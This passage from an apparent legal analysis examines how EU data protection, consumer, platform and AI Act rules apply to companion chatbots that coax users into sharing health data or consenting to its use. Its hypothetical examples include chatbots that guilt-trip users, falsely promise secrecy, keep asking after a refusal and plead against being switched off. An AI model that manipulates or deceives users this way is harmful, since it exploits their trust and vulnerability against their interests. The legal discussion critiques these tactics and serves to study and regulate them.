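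Hiddenness is an imperfect test, however. A shop's background music influences customers without their noticing, but few people would call their purchases invalid. A guilt trip can be manipulative even when it is open. When a chatbot says it will feel abandoned, the user sees what she is being pushed to do and may do it anyway.

#### The comparison with undue influence

Contract law has dealt with trusted persuaders for much longer. In English law, a court can set aside a contract or gift if one person obtained it through undue influence over another. The claimant can prove actual pressure, or the court can infer undue influence from the circumstances. The House of Lords explained the second route in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* in 2001, a group of cases in which most of the claimants were wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. To use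 this route, the claimant must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other person and that ordinary motives do not readily explain the transaction. The other side must then produce evidence that she acted freely, for example that she had independent advice.

Consent can be invalid even if the person who obtained it did not behave badly. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a religious sisterhood and gave most of her property to its head. The court found no unfair pressure, but the sisterhood's rules forbade members to seek outside advice without permission, and the judges thought she could originally have recovered what was left of the gift. She lost because she waited too long to sue after leaving.

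These rules do not apply directly to the GDPR, whose terms have their own meaning throughout the EU, but they help make the objection to simulated friendship more precise. Under them, a relationship of trust would not be enough to undo the user's agreement. The court would also look at what she agreed to. If she let the companion remember her diagnosis, she has an obvious motive, which is to avoid explaining it again. If she let the company give her diagnosis to advertisers for ten years, the agreement needs explaining, and she may have agreed because she trusted the chatbot.

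The company would then have to show that she had acted freely. A message from outside the conversation, a day to think it over, or a suggestion that she talk to someone else first could help it do so. A chatbot that discouraged her from asking a friend would weaken the company's case, much as the sisterhood's rule weakened the sisterhood's.

The strongest objection to the broad version of this view is that it would invalidate too much consent. If simulated friendship were always improper, nobody could validly consent to anything in a companion app, including functions that users want and that do them little harm. Many users also choose the friendship knowing that it is artificial. The narrower version, which applies only when trust is combined with a surprising or one-sided request, avoids this problem and fits the GDPR better, because the controller already has the burden of proof.

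### Barring some uses whatever the user says

The third position is that consent is the wrong way to protect users. Even if courts could measure undue influence exactly, they would do so years after the conversation, one transcript at a time. Users have to protect themselves during the same conversation that made them less cautious. Workers cannot sign away their right to a safe workplace, because lawmakers expect that employers would get them to sign. By the same reasoning, the law could forbid companies to base advertising on what people tell a companion chatbot about their health, or to sell that information to insurers, even if the users agreed.

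The GDPR already allows some limits on what people can consent to. Under Article 9, explicit consent can lift the ban on processing sensitive data unless EU or national law prevents it. A parliament could use that exception for companion chatbots without changing the GDPR. The EDPB also holds that consent does not justify collecting data that is unnecessary for the stated purpose if the collection would be fundamentally unfair.

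The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would add nearly twenty fairly specific obligations for businesses that deal with consumers online, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and EU governments have not yet taken positions on it. Such obligations prohibit particular conduct, so nobody has to examine an individual user's state of mind.

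The strongest objection to a ban is that it also binds people who have thought carefully about their decision. Someone with a rare disease might want researchers to read everything she has told her companion, because her diary of symptoms could help others. Legislators are also slow to list forbidden uses, and companies can find uses that are not listed.

The objection is much weaker if the ban is narrow. Few people with a rare disease need to be able to consent to their confessions being used to sell supplements, and banning that use would not affect research. A narrow ban is also compatible with the view that adults can resist a friendly chatbot. They could still decide for themselves about memory and research, where mistakes are less serious, while the law prohibited the uses that give companies the most to gain from exploiting their trust. But only legislators can introduce such a ban,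 and until they do, authorities have to rely on the rules on fairness and consent.

### Loneliness, crisis and youth

A message that is harmless to one user can be hard for another to resist. In its guidelines on deceptive design, the EDPB says that vulnerable groups, such as children, older people, people with impaired sight and those with fewer digital skills, are often less able to recognise manipulative design and less aware that anyone is trying to influence them. It does not mention loneliness or emotional crisis, but its list is not exhaustive.

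A lonely adult can understand a request about his data and decide on it as well as anyone else, but loneliness can make it harder to refuse. If a widower who chats to a companion every evening believes that saying no might spoil his only regular conversation, his position is closer to that of an employee afraid to refuse a boss than to that of a shopper declining a discount. A company can reduce that fear by telling him, before he answers, that nothing will change if he refuses, and by making sure that nothing does.

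The company may also know that he is lonely, because he has told the chatbot. It would struggle to argue that its system recognised his loneliness well enough to comfort him, but not when it asked for his data. A separate check for vulnerable users would mean analysing people's moods, which may involve more sensitive data. Using the same careful request for everyone would be simpler.

Someone writing during a panic attack is unlikely to consider how long their data will be stored. A crisis is usually temporary, so the company loses nothing by asking for consent the next day. Article 9 allows a controller to use health data to protect someone's life when that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, but a frightened person who can still type may not meet that condition. Even if they did, the exception would cover getting help, not training a model on the conversation. If an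 app obtained consent for training during a crisis, the timing would itself count against the company.

About a third of 15- to 22-year-olds in Germany use or have used AI as an emotional companion, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie. Some of them are old enough to consent to online services without a parent, but that does not show that a particular consent was freely given. The EDPB expects emotional steering to affect children more strongly, because commands can make them feel obliged to answer, for example to seem popular. A companion that tells a 16-year-old "best friends tell each other everything" puts that kind of pressure on them.

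For younger children, a parent's permission solves only part of the problem, because the parent approves the account before the first conversation and cannot know what the chatbot will later say to get the child to share more.

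## Which European rules on dark patterns reach a chatbot?

Several European laws, including the GDPR, forbid companies to steer people by deceptive or manipulative means, whether or not consent was valid. But lawmakers wrote them mostly with screens, shops and salespeople in mind, so it is not obvious which ones cover a companion chatbot.

### Fairness and design duties in the GDPR

The GDPR has the widest reach, because it applies to every controller, whatever service it runs. Article 5 requires controllers to process data fairly, and Article 25 requires them to build data protection into their services and process only the data they need by default. Authorities have used both articles against the wording and layout of screens.

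In September 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million over its treatment of users aged 13 to 17 in the second half of 2020. Their accounts were public by default, and two pop-ups steered them away from more private options. The first appeared during registration and let them make the account private or press "Skip", which left it public. The second appeared when they posted a video and showed "Post Now" in bold, dark text beside a paler "Cancel". Anyone who wanted to post privately had to press "Cancel" and then look for the setting.

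The Irish authority's draft decision did not treat the pop-ups as unfair. The Berlin authority objected, and the EDPB, which settles disputes between national authorities, required Ireland to add a finding that they breached the fairness principle. Most of the other findings concerned the public accounts, a feature that let unverified adults link their accounts to teenagers' accounts, and poor information for users. The total fine is therefore a poor guide to the fine an unfair pop-up would bring on its own. The reasoning about the pop-ups is easier to apply to a chatbot. If a user can accept the storage of her diagnosis by typing "yes" but has to search a settings menu to refuse, the design has the same fault as TikTok's.

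In February 2023, in Italy's first decision on dark patterns, the Garante fined the marketing company Ediscom €300,000. Ediscom collected people's details through its websites. If visitors did not agree to marketing and to the sharing of their data with other companies, a pop-up urged them to reconsider. They could continue without agreeing only through a link in small, plain text outside the pop-up. The EDPB considers this kind of "Are you sure?" prompt unfair.

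France's CNIL fined the Irish subsidiary of the clothing retailer SHEIN €150 million in September 2025 over cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. SHEIN's site placed advertising cookies as soon as people arrived, and kept placing and reading them after people clicked "Reject all". SHEIN said it would appeal. The cookie rules come from a separate EU directive on electronic communications, but they use the GDPR's definition of consent. A companion app would have a comparable problem if the chatbot replied "Of course, I'll forget it" but the company kept the diagnosis in its database.

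All three cases concerned fixed screens, which an investigator can see much as the user saw them. The duty of fairness is not limited to screens, and several of the EDPB's categories of deceptive design concern wording. But no authority appears to have fined a company under the GDPR for what its chatbot said to obtain data.

### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates online intermediaries such as social networks and marketplaces. Its Article 25 (unrelated to Article 25 of the GDPR) prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions.

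In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, one of which was the deceptive design of its blue checkmark, under Article 25. Anyone could buy the "verified" mark, and X did not meaningfully check who was behind the account. A chatbot that claims to be a licensed therapist also gives a false sign of identity that people rely on, so the case gives some support for applying Article 25 to conversations.

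The first obstacle is that Article 25 binds only online platforms, which store information at their users' request and disseminate it to the public. Messages to a companion chatbot are private, so an app that offers nothing else is not a platform. Snap's My AI differs because it is part of Snapchat, which is a platform. Character.AI is harder to classify, because its users publish the characters they create but their chats are private. The smallest companies are exempt even if they run a platform.

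The second obstacle is that the ban in Article 25 of the DSA does not apply to practices covered by the GDPR or by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on unfair selling. If a chatbot inside a social network keeps pressing a user to let it remember her illness, the GDPR covers the practice because it concerns personal data. If the chatbot presses her to buy a premium subscription, consumer law covers it. Article 25 would apply if the chatbot talked her out of reporting a hateful post, which involves neither a purchase nor a choice about her data. The ban therefore adds little for elicited disclosures and consent given in chat, which always concern personal data.

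Article 26(3) of the DSA matters more to the woman with multiple sclerosis, because it forbids platforms to show people advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates something about a person, such as their health or interests. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), which the board adopted in final form on 17 September 2026, explain that this ban applies even if the platform has a valid legal basis and a valid exception to Article 9. So a platform could not use a profile of her illness to choose advertisements, even if its chatbot persuaded her fairly and obtained her explicit consent by a perfect procedure.

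The same guidelines cover recommender systems, which decide what content people see. A platform that offers one version based on profiling and one without should present them equally and not nudge people towards profiling. The EDPB also expects the authorities that enforce the two laws to consult each other, partly to avoid punishing a company twice for the same conduct.

The DSA has a stricter tier for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million in 2025, by OpenAI's count. Search engines in this tier must mainly assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to users' mental well-being and data protection, and undergo independent audits. These duties could lead a company to examine how its chatbot gets people to talk about themselves. However, placing ChatGPT in this tier as a search engine does not by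 itself bring it under Article 25, which bans manipulative interfaces.

### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, applies to any business that deals with consumers in the EU, so it covers companion apps that are not platforms. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices, and its general clause bans conduct that falls short of professional diligence and distorts consumers' behaviour. An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances.

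Two practices banned by that list resemble things a companion chatbot might say. The first is telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they do not buy. A chatbot that says it will feel abandoned makes the same kind of appeal to guilt, though it does not claim that a job is at risk. The second is giving the false impression that the trader is not acting for business purposes. A chatbot that says "I'm not a company, I'm just your friend" comes close to this. Neither comparison is exact, and courts interpret the list strictly because the practices on it are banned without further assessment.

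#### Is giving up data a transactional decision?

A practice not on that list is generally unfair only if it leads, or is likely to lead, the consumer to take a "transactional decision" she would not have taken otherwise. The directive defines this as a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right. Telling a chatbot about an illness does not obviously fit this definition, since the woman has bought nothing by doing so.

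There are two ways round this limit. First, the Court of Justice reads "transactional decision" broadly. It held in *Trento Sviluppo* (C-281/12, 2013) that the term includes decisions directly related to a purchase, such as entering a shop. Continuing to use an app, or upgrading to a version with a better memory, could also qualify. Second, the data can be treated as what users give in exchange for the service. In 2018 Italy's competition authority fined Facebook for telling people that the service was free without making clear, at sign-up, that it made money from their data. Italy's highest administrative court upheld that finding, and a €5 million fine, in 2021.

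The Italian case supports the view that joining a service that earns money from data is a transactional decision, even if the user pays nothing. It gives weaker support for treating each later disclosure as one. A consumer authority would do better to argue that the chatbot's conduct kept the user in the service, where she continued to disclose information.

#### Compass Banca and cognitive bias

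Whether conduct is unfair usually depends on its effect on the average consumer, whom the Court describes as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22, November 2024), the Court had to decide whether this description allows for cognitive biases, which are predictable errors in judgment.

The Italian lender Compass Banca offered personal loans together with insurance policies unrelated to the loans. Customers could take the loan alone, but Italy's competition authority thought the presentation led them to believe they could not. This effect, in which the presentation of options changes what people choose, is called framing. The authority found the practice aggressive and fined the company €4.7 million. It had also wanted at least seven days between signing the two contracts.

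The Court kept its description of the average consumer but accepted that a bias may impair even that consumer's decisions. An authority can therefore take psychology into account, but showing that a bias exists is not enough. It must also show that the practice would distort the behaviour of a reasonably careful person in the circumstances. Offering a loan and insurance together is not unfair in all circumstances. If an authority finds a practice unfair, it may require a reasonable period for reflection, unless a less restrictive measure would be as effective.

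For companion chatbots, this answers the objection that a sensible adult would not fall for a machine's sympathy. A consumer authority could use experiments like the London trial, in which a sympathetic chatbot reassured people while it collected their data. The authority would still need to link this effect to a transactional decision, which the trial did not measure. As a remedy, it could order a company to wait a day after a distressing conversation before asking to store what the user said.

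The directive's rules on aggressive practices would apply to some cases without any need for psychological evidence. They cover undue influence, which means using a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without threats. When deciding whether a practice is aggressive, authorities consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A chatbot that brought up a user's recent diagnosis to sell her a subscription could well meet that description.

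### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The directive was not written for services that earn money from attention and data. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would repeal the directive, carry over its substance and add rules on dark patterns, addictive design, unfair personalisation and other digital practices. Busch, a professor of European business law, calls the act the biggest reform of consumer law in twenty years (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026, *Digitalregeln*).

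Member states have to write a directive into their own law, whereas a regulation applies directly. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the main reason for moving from a directive to a regulation is enforcement. The Commission wants to pursue large cross-border cases itself, and it can do so only under rules that apply directly. It could then fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Where national authorities handle cross-border cases together, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4 per cent of turnover in the countries concerned.

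#### Does "online interface" cover a conversation?

Article 10(1) would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording largely follows Article 25 of the DSA, but would close its two main gaps. It would bind every trader with an online interface, including the provider of a companion app that is not a platform, and it would apply to practices that the DSA leaves to consumer law and the GDPR.

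Article 10(1) refers to interfaces and does not mention conversations. The DSA defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, which clearly covers a chat window. It is less clear whether the sentences a model writes are part of the interface or part of the service it delivers. A company would say they are the service, like a film played in an app, but the prohibition covers how a trader designs, organises and operates the interface. If the operator's system prompt tells the model to ask again after a refusal, the operator has organised the software to do that, just as Ediscom organised its pop-up.

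The word "otherwise" creates a second difficulty. On one reading, manipulating a consumer is enough for a breach. On the other, the word implies that deception and manipulation matter only as ways of distorting economic behaviour. A company could then argue that confiding in a chatbot is not economic. Article 3(3) would weaken that argument because, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), it confirms that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. A companion that makes a user feel guilty about logging off would then influence such a decision, and so perhaps would one that asks personal questions to keep her talking.

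#### The blacklist

An annex to the proposal bans ten deceptive practices outright. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, an Italian news report, listed the ten in a leaked draft. About half concern shopping, such as false claims about popularity and repeated warnings that stock is running low. Others could easily occur in a chat:

- putting constant pressure on people to change a choice they have already made
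- presenting the refusal of an offer as the wrong choice
- wrongly suggesting that there is no alternative
- sending misleading notifications that imply somebody has contacted the user.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, confirms that the published list includes fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The ban on repeated attempts could be the most useful for consent given in chat. The woman with multiple sclerosis would only need to show that she had refused to let the app remember her diagnosis and that it kept asking, and her transcript would show both. Whether a chatbot's notification counts as fake is more debatable. If her phone shows "Sam misses you" and Sam is a chatbot, she may know that no person has written to her.

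The Commission could add practices to the list by delegated act, which does not require a new law. Chatbot tactics change quickly, so this power could matter. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over it, because EU legislators may not leave the essential elements of a law to the Commission.

#### Chatbots that simulate relationships

Two days before publication, journalists reported that a leaked draft contained rules for AI that simulates personal relationships to keep people talking. *EU priprema zakon protiv zavisnosti od društvenih mreža i AI četbotova* (2026), a Serbian summary of Bloomberg's report, described the rules as part of a duty to let adults switch off features that make them spend too much time on a service. On that description, companion chatbots would have remained legal.

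According to Domínguez de Olazábal, Article 17 of the published text still lists "certain AI interactions", along with autoplay, endless scrolling and engagement streaks, as features that can encourage compulsive use. It largely requires companies to let people turn these features off. This works for autoplay because a video app is still useful without it. It is harder to say what remains of a companion app once the user has turned off the simulated relationship. Perhaps the company could keep the character and remove the parts designed to prolong the chat, such as pleas to stay a little longer.

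Article 29 separately prohibits any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A companion chatbot that argued with a user who pressed the off switch, for example by saying "Please don't do this to me", would probably breach it.

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act of 17 September 2026 goes further for minors. It would require providers of AI companions accessible to minors to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*. The duty would also apply to general chatbots. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. According to Busch and colleagues' report, the Digital Fairness Act would give way to the KIDS Act and the DSA where they overlap.

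#### Sensitive data in advertising

Article 12 would extend the DSA's ban on advertising based on sensitive profiles to traders outside the DSA. A companion app that is not a platform could then no longer sell advertising based on a profile built from a user's diagnosis. If the ban works as the EDPB says the DSA's does, the user's explicit consent would not lift it. The law would then partly adopt the argument for barring some uses of confessions altogether.

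The ban covers only advertising based on profiling. It would not stop the company from training a model on her messages or passing them to an insurer, though the GDPR would still govern both. A company might also claim, as Snap did in Cologne, that its advertisements respond only to the current chat and involve no profile. Article 9 of the GDPR would still apply, as the Cologne court held, but explicit consent could then make the advertising lawful.

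The Commission's impact assessment also favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include one, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. An advertiser could therefore still target someone because she is lonely, as long as it did not use special category data to do so.

#### Who counts as vulnerable

Under the present directive, authorities can judge a practice by its effect on a group, rather than on the average consumer, if the group is vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The proposal replaces infirmity with disability and adds any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

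Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category such as the elderly. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital rights group EDRi, is more critical. She argues that exhaustion, loneliness, distress or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies observe these states and adapt to them. Both have a point, since the new wording covers more kinds of vulnerability but only when they are serious. A recent bereavement would probably qualify, but the ordinary loneliness of the widower who chats to a companion chatbot every evening might not, even though it is what makes him reluctant to refuse.

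### Objections from critics and industry

Consumer and digital rights groups mostly support the proposal but think it leaves too much to the user. Domínguez de Olazábal mainly objects to the off switch. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default, but rejected the idea partly over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Yet among consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent wanted consumers to opt in to such features. She expects confusing settings, irritated users and eventually a campaign to weaken the rules, as happened with cookie banners. She also worries that companies will claim a manipulative feature is lawful because people could have turned it off.

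Her objection is particularly strong for companion chatbots. Someone who resents autoplay can look for the setting, but a user who enjoys her companion's attention has no reason to look for one, and the more effective the persuasion is, the less likely she is to use it. But if the relationship were off by default, people who chose the app for that purpose would find it useless until they changed the setting.

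In May 2026, the DSA Observatory (2026), an academic research project on EU platform law, recommended extending the general rules by defining "digital commercial practices" to include all the designs and interactions that consumers encounter online. That would have settled whether the rules cover a conversation.

Technology trade associations objected to a new act before its text existed. In October 2025 DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital fairness* (2025) argued that the act would duplicate existing law, which already covers manipulative design and addictive features. CCIA Europe (2025) asked the Commission to focus on consistent enforcement and to recognise that personalisation has value for consumers. Busch disagrees that the act would duplicate existing law, and thinks the proposal deals with the matters that the DSA and the EU's AI Act leave out.

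Guilt trips and false claims of friendship by a chatbot can already breach the GDPR's duty of fairness or the 2005 directive, so the industry is partly right that existing law is enough. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but points out that this has not stopped it from spreading. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, cites a 2022 study for the Commission that found at least one dark pattern on 97 per cent of the most popular websites and apps. A blacklist would spare authorities from proving each time that a tactic distorted people's decisions. But a chatbot can phrase the same pressure in many ways, so authorities would still need the general principles.

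The new rules would not apply soon. The proposal gives companies 12 months to comply after it enters into force, and Busch and colleagues' report cites a timetable under which it would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. Until then, authorities could act against a manipulative companion chatbot under the GDPR and the 2005 directive, and under the DSA where the chatbot belongs to a platform.

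## When does the EU AI Act forbid the persuasion itself?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on developing, selling and using artificial intelligence, bans some manipulation even if the company behind it collects no personal data. The GDPR, by contrast, regulates what a company with a manipulative chatbot does with personal data. The AI Act's ban applies only if the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so it probably does not cover most chatbots that coax people into talking about themselves.

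Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative and deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Both have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its detailed reading of them in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They have been available in all official EU languages since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission has promised regular reviews but does not appear to have changed their substance.

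Suppose the woman with multiple sclerosis has not yet told her companion chatbot about her illness. The company's system prompt instructs the chatbot to find out about users' health. When she mentions being tired, the chatbot replies that it often feels exhausted too and hides it from everyone. It asks what is wrong and promises that her answer will stay between them. She tells it her diagnosis, and the company uses it to show her advertisements for expensive supplements.

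### Manipulative and deceptive techniques

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions are all met:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. It must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she takes one she would not otherwise have taken.
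- This causes her or someone else significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

The companion company easily meets the first condition. If it built its app on another firm's model, both firms may have duties. The Commission expects the maker of a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation, and companies that use the chatbot not to bypass them.

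#### Did the chatbot use a prohibited technique?

Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness. Most of the Commission's examples involve hidden images or sounds, which have little in common with a typed conversation. In one example that is closer to an elicited disclosure, a game reads the player's brain activity through a headset and secretly trains her brain to reveal bank details or intimate information.

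A purposefully manipulative technique is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. It often exploits biases or emotional weaknesses. The person may be aware of the influence, as long as she cannot control or resist it, so an open guilt trip could qualify. The Commission does not think the company must also intend significant harm, although Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the guidelines as requiring that intent.

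The company does not have to intend the manipulation. A model may learn manipulative tactics from its training data, or because people rated those tactics highly during training. The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the company has taken appropriate precautions against likely significant harm. That exception would not help a company that used the system prompt to instruct its chatbot to find out about users' health.

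Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The promise that her answer would stay between them fits this description well. The company might argue that the model made it up. The Commission accepts that such errors may fall outside the ban if the company has warned users and built in safeguards, and if the system is neither intended for nor used in sensitive contexts such as health. A chatbot instructed to ask about health is unlikely to qualify for that exception.

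An authority therefore has a better case against the false promise than against the sympathy. The case against the story about exhaustion is less clear, because users may take it as fiction.

#### Did it distort her decision?

The Commission says that a person needs to understand her options, their risks and benefits, and how the system may affect her behaviour to make an informed decision. The woman did not know that the company would use her answer for advertising, or that it had told the chatbot to ask. The Act forbids the persuasion only if it substantially impaired her judgement.

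Article 5(1)(a) is broader here than the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which usually requires a transactional decision. The AI Act applies to decisions of any kind, and the Commission reads it as covering behaviour too. The company could not escape the ban by arguing that confiding in a chatbot is not a purchase.

It could argue instead that she would have told the chatbot anyway. In the London trial, people gave at least as much personal information to chatbots that asked bluntly as to the sympathetic one. But this woman had kept her illness secret at work, so the promise of secrecy may well have mattered to her. The Commission normally asks how a technique would affect the average member of the group it targets. If the manipulation is highly personalised, though, authorities can examine its effect on a particular person. That approach suits a companion that adapts to each user.

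### Is loss of privacy a significant harm?

Her case is most likely to fail on the harm condition. The Commission lists the main types of harm as physical, psychological, financial and economic. It understands "significant harm" as a significant adverse effect on people's health or their financial and economic interests. An advertiser's knowledge of her diagnosis does not clearly fall under any of these.

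There are arguments for including it. The Commission refers to the "main types" of harm, which suggests that there may be others, and it names data protection and private life among the rights that Article 5 protects. It says that long-lasting or irreversible harm typically meets the threshold, and even if the company deletes her diagnosis, it cannot make the people who have already seen it forget it. The number of people affected also matters, and a popular companion app could harm millions in the same way.

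The arguments against are stronger. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because breaches interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. It also says the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. In its view, dark patterns prohibited by the Digital Services Act fall under Article 5(1)(a) only when they are likely to cause significant harm. So pressing someone to give up data is not enough by itself. Even the brain-reading game example concerns intimate information revealed "in a manner that can cause them significant harm", which treats the disclosure as a possible cause of harm, not as the harm itself.

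An authority would have a better case if it could point to further consequences, such as the woman losing her job after her employer learned of the illness, or spending her savings on supplements that do not work. It could act before the harm happened if the harm was reasonably likely, and would consider whether the company could have foreseen it and what the company did to prevent it. But the law requires the distorted behaviour to lead to the harm, and the more steps between her disclosure and her loss, the easier it is for the company to dispute the connection.

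A connection would be easier to show if the chatbot promoted the supplements itself. In one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot's advertisements exploit users' emotional dependency to push them into significantly harmful financial decisions. The Commission thinks such a system is likely to be prohibited if the other conditions are met. An ordinary banner ad for vitamins that she scrolls past would not be prohibited.

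The Commission also gives two examples of companion apps, one that the ban covers and one that it does not. The first uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent on it, potentially causing serious harm such as suicidal behaviour. The second also uses human-like features to keep people engaged, but does not otherwise manipulate them in a way likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Neither example deals with what the company learns about the user.

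### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a vulnerability resulting from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, even if they use no subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. It does not mention impairing an informed decision, because lawmakers assumed that these people are already less able to protect themselves. The system must still materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

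#### Why loneliness does not count

Article 5(1)(b) probably does not protect the widower who talks to a companion chatbot every evening, because the Commission considers that loneliness can affect anyone and so is not a "specific" social or economic situation. Extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority do count, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may. A man who confides in a chatbot after losing his job could therefore have more protection than the widower.

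The widower might still qualify because of his age if the chatbot exploited, for example, a decline in his memory. Being old and lonely would not be enough. The Commission adds that exploiting loneliness may come under Article 5(1)(a), but an authority would then also have to prove that the chatbot used a prohibited technique.

Children have more protection. The Commission thinks that an AI system that simulates human emotion can exploit children's vulnerabilities, foster unhealthy attachment and make them anxious or dependent. It also thinks that a risk acceptable for an adult is often unacceptable for a child. A 16-year-old whose AI companion says that "best friends tell each other everything" would therefore have a better case than an adult. The authority would still have to identify the significant harm, which might be damage to the teenager's relationships rather than the disclosure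 of a secret.

#### Does multiple sclerosis count as a disability?

The woman with multiple sclerosis may count as disabled, depending on how the illness affects her. The guidelines define disability as a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, together with other barriers, keeps someone from participating fully in society. But the vulnerability has to result from the disability. A physical illness does not in itself make someone easier to persuade, and the company could argue that the chatbot exploited only her loneliness.

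Her case is stronger for what happens after she tells the chatbot. The company then knows about her illness and uses it to choose advertisements. If it offers her false hope of a cure when she is frightened of becoming more disabled, it uses a fear that comes directly from her condition. In a similar example from the Commission, a therapeutic chatbot exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. But the authority would still need evidence of a significant loss, and a few wasted euros would not be enough.

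### The line between persuasion and manipulation

The Act does not prohibit lawful persuasion. The Commission describes persuasion as transparent influence that gives people accurate information and leaves them able to judge it. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation is mostly covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. The Commission accepts a system that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge to give them better support. It objects to one that secretly detects when people are most likely to buy and then offers them higher-priced products.

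The legal researcher Théo Antunes defines persuasion more narrowly than the Commission does. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*, he counts influence as persuasion only when the system tries to convince people by logical reasoning. A chatbot that comforted a user to win her agreement would fail that test, but it could pass the Commission's if it were open about that purpose.

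Consent can affect whether a technique counts as manipulative. The Commission's example is a language course that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster, which is not manipulative if users know about the techniques and freely choose the course. Consenting to be influenced is different from consenting to the use of one's data. A user may choose an AI companion because it flatters her without agreeing that the company may sell advertising based on her health.

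The Commission also treats complying with the GDPR as a sign of lawful persuasion and evading it as a sign of manipulation. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reads this as a suggestion that compliance should reduce the risk of manipulation. That is reasonable for an advertiser that explains what it does with people's data, but circular for a companion app that obtained consent through the conversation under dispute. The company would be citing the user's consent as evidence that the persuasion was lawful, although that consent is valid only if the persuasion left the user free to refuse.

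The Commission stresses that a practice Article 5 does not prohibit can still breach the GDPR. The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, announced that the EDPB and the Commission would issue joint guidelines in 2026 on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. Roccia reports in *A view from Brussels* that an EDPB official said the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability. She does not list manipulation among the topics. Neither the Commission nor the EDPB appears to have published even a draft by early December 2026.

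### Invalid consent without any harm

*EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the AI Act as a product safety regulation and the GDPR as a law that directly protects fundamental rights. This explains much of the difference between them, since a safety regulator asks whether a product is dangerous and a data protection authority asks whether the company was entitled to use the data.

Suppose the woman typed "I consent" only because the chatbot made her feel guilty, and then ignored the advertisements. She lost no money and slept no worse, so Article 5(1)(a) would almost certainly not apply. Her consent could still be invalid, in which case the company had no right to use her diagnosis.

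| | Consent under the GDPR | Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What makes the conduct unlawful | Any one condition for consent is missing and no other legal ground applies | All four conditions of the ban are met |
| Harm | Not required | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| Who has to prove the case | The company must show valid consent | The authority must show a breach |
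| Effect of the user's agreement | It can make the processing lawful | It does not lift the ban, but can help show that the influence was lawful persuasion |
| Enforcement | Data protection authorities and courts | Mainly national market surveillance authorities, which check product safety |
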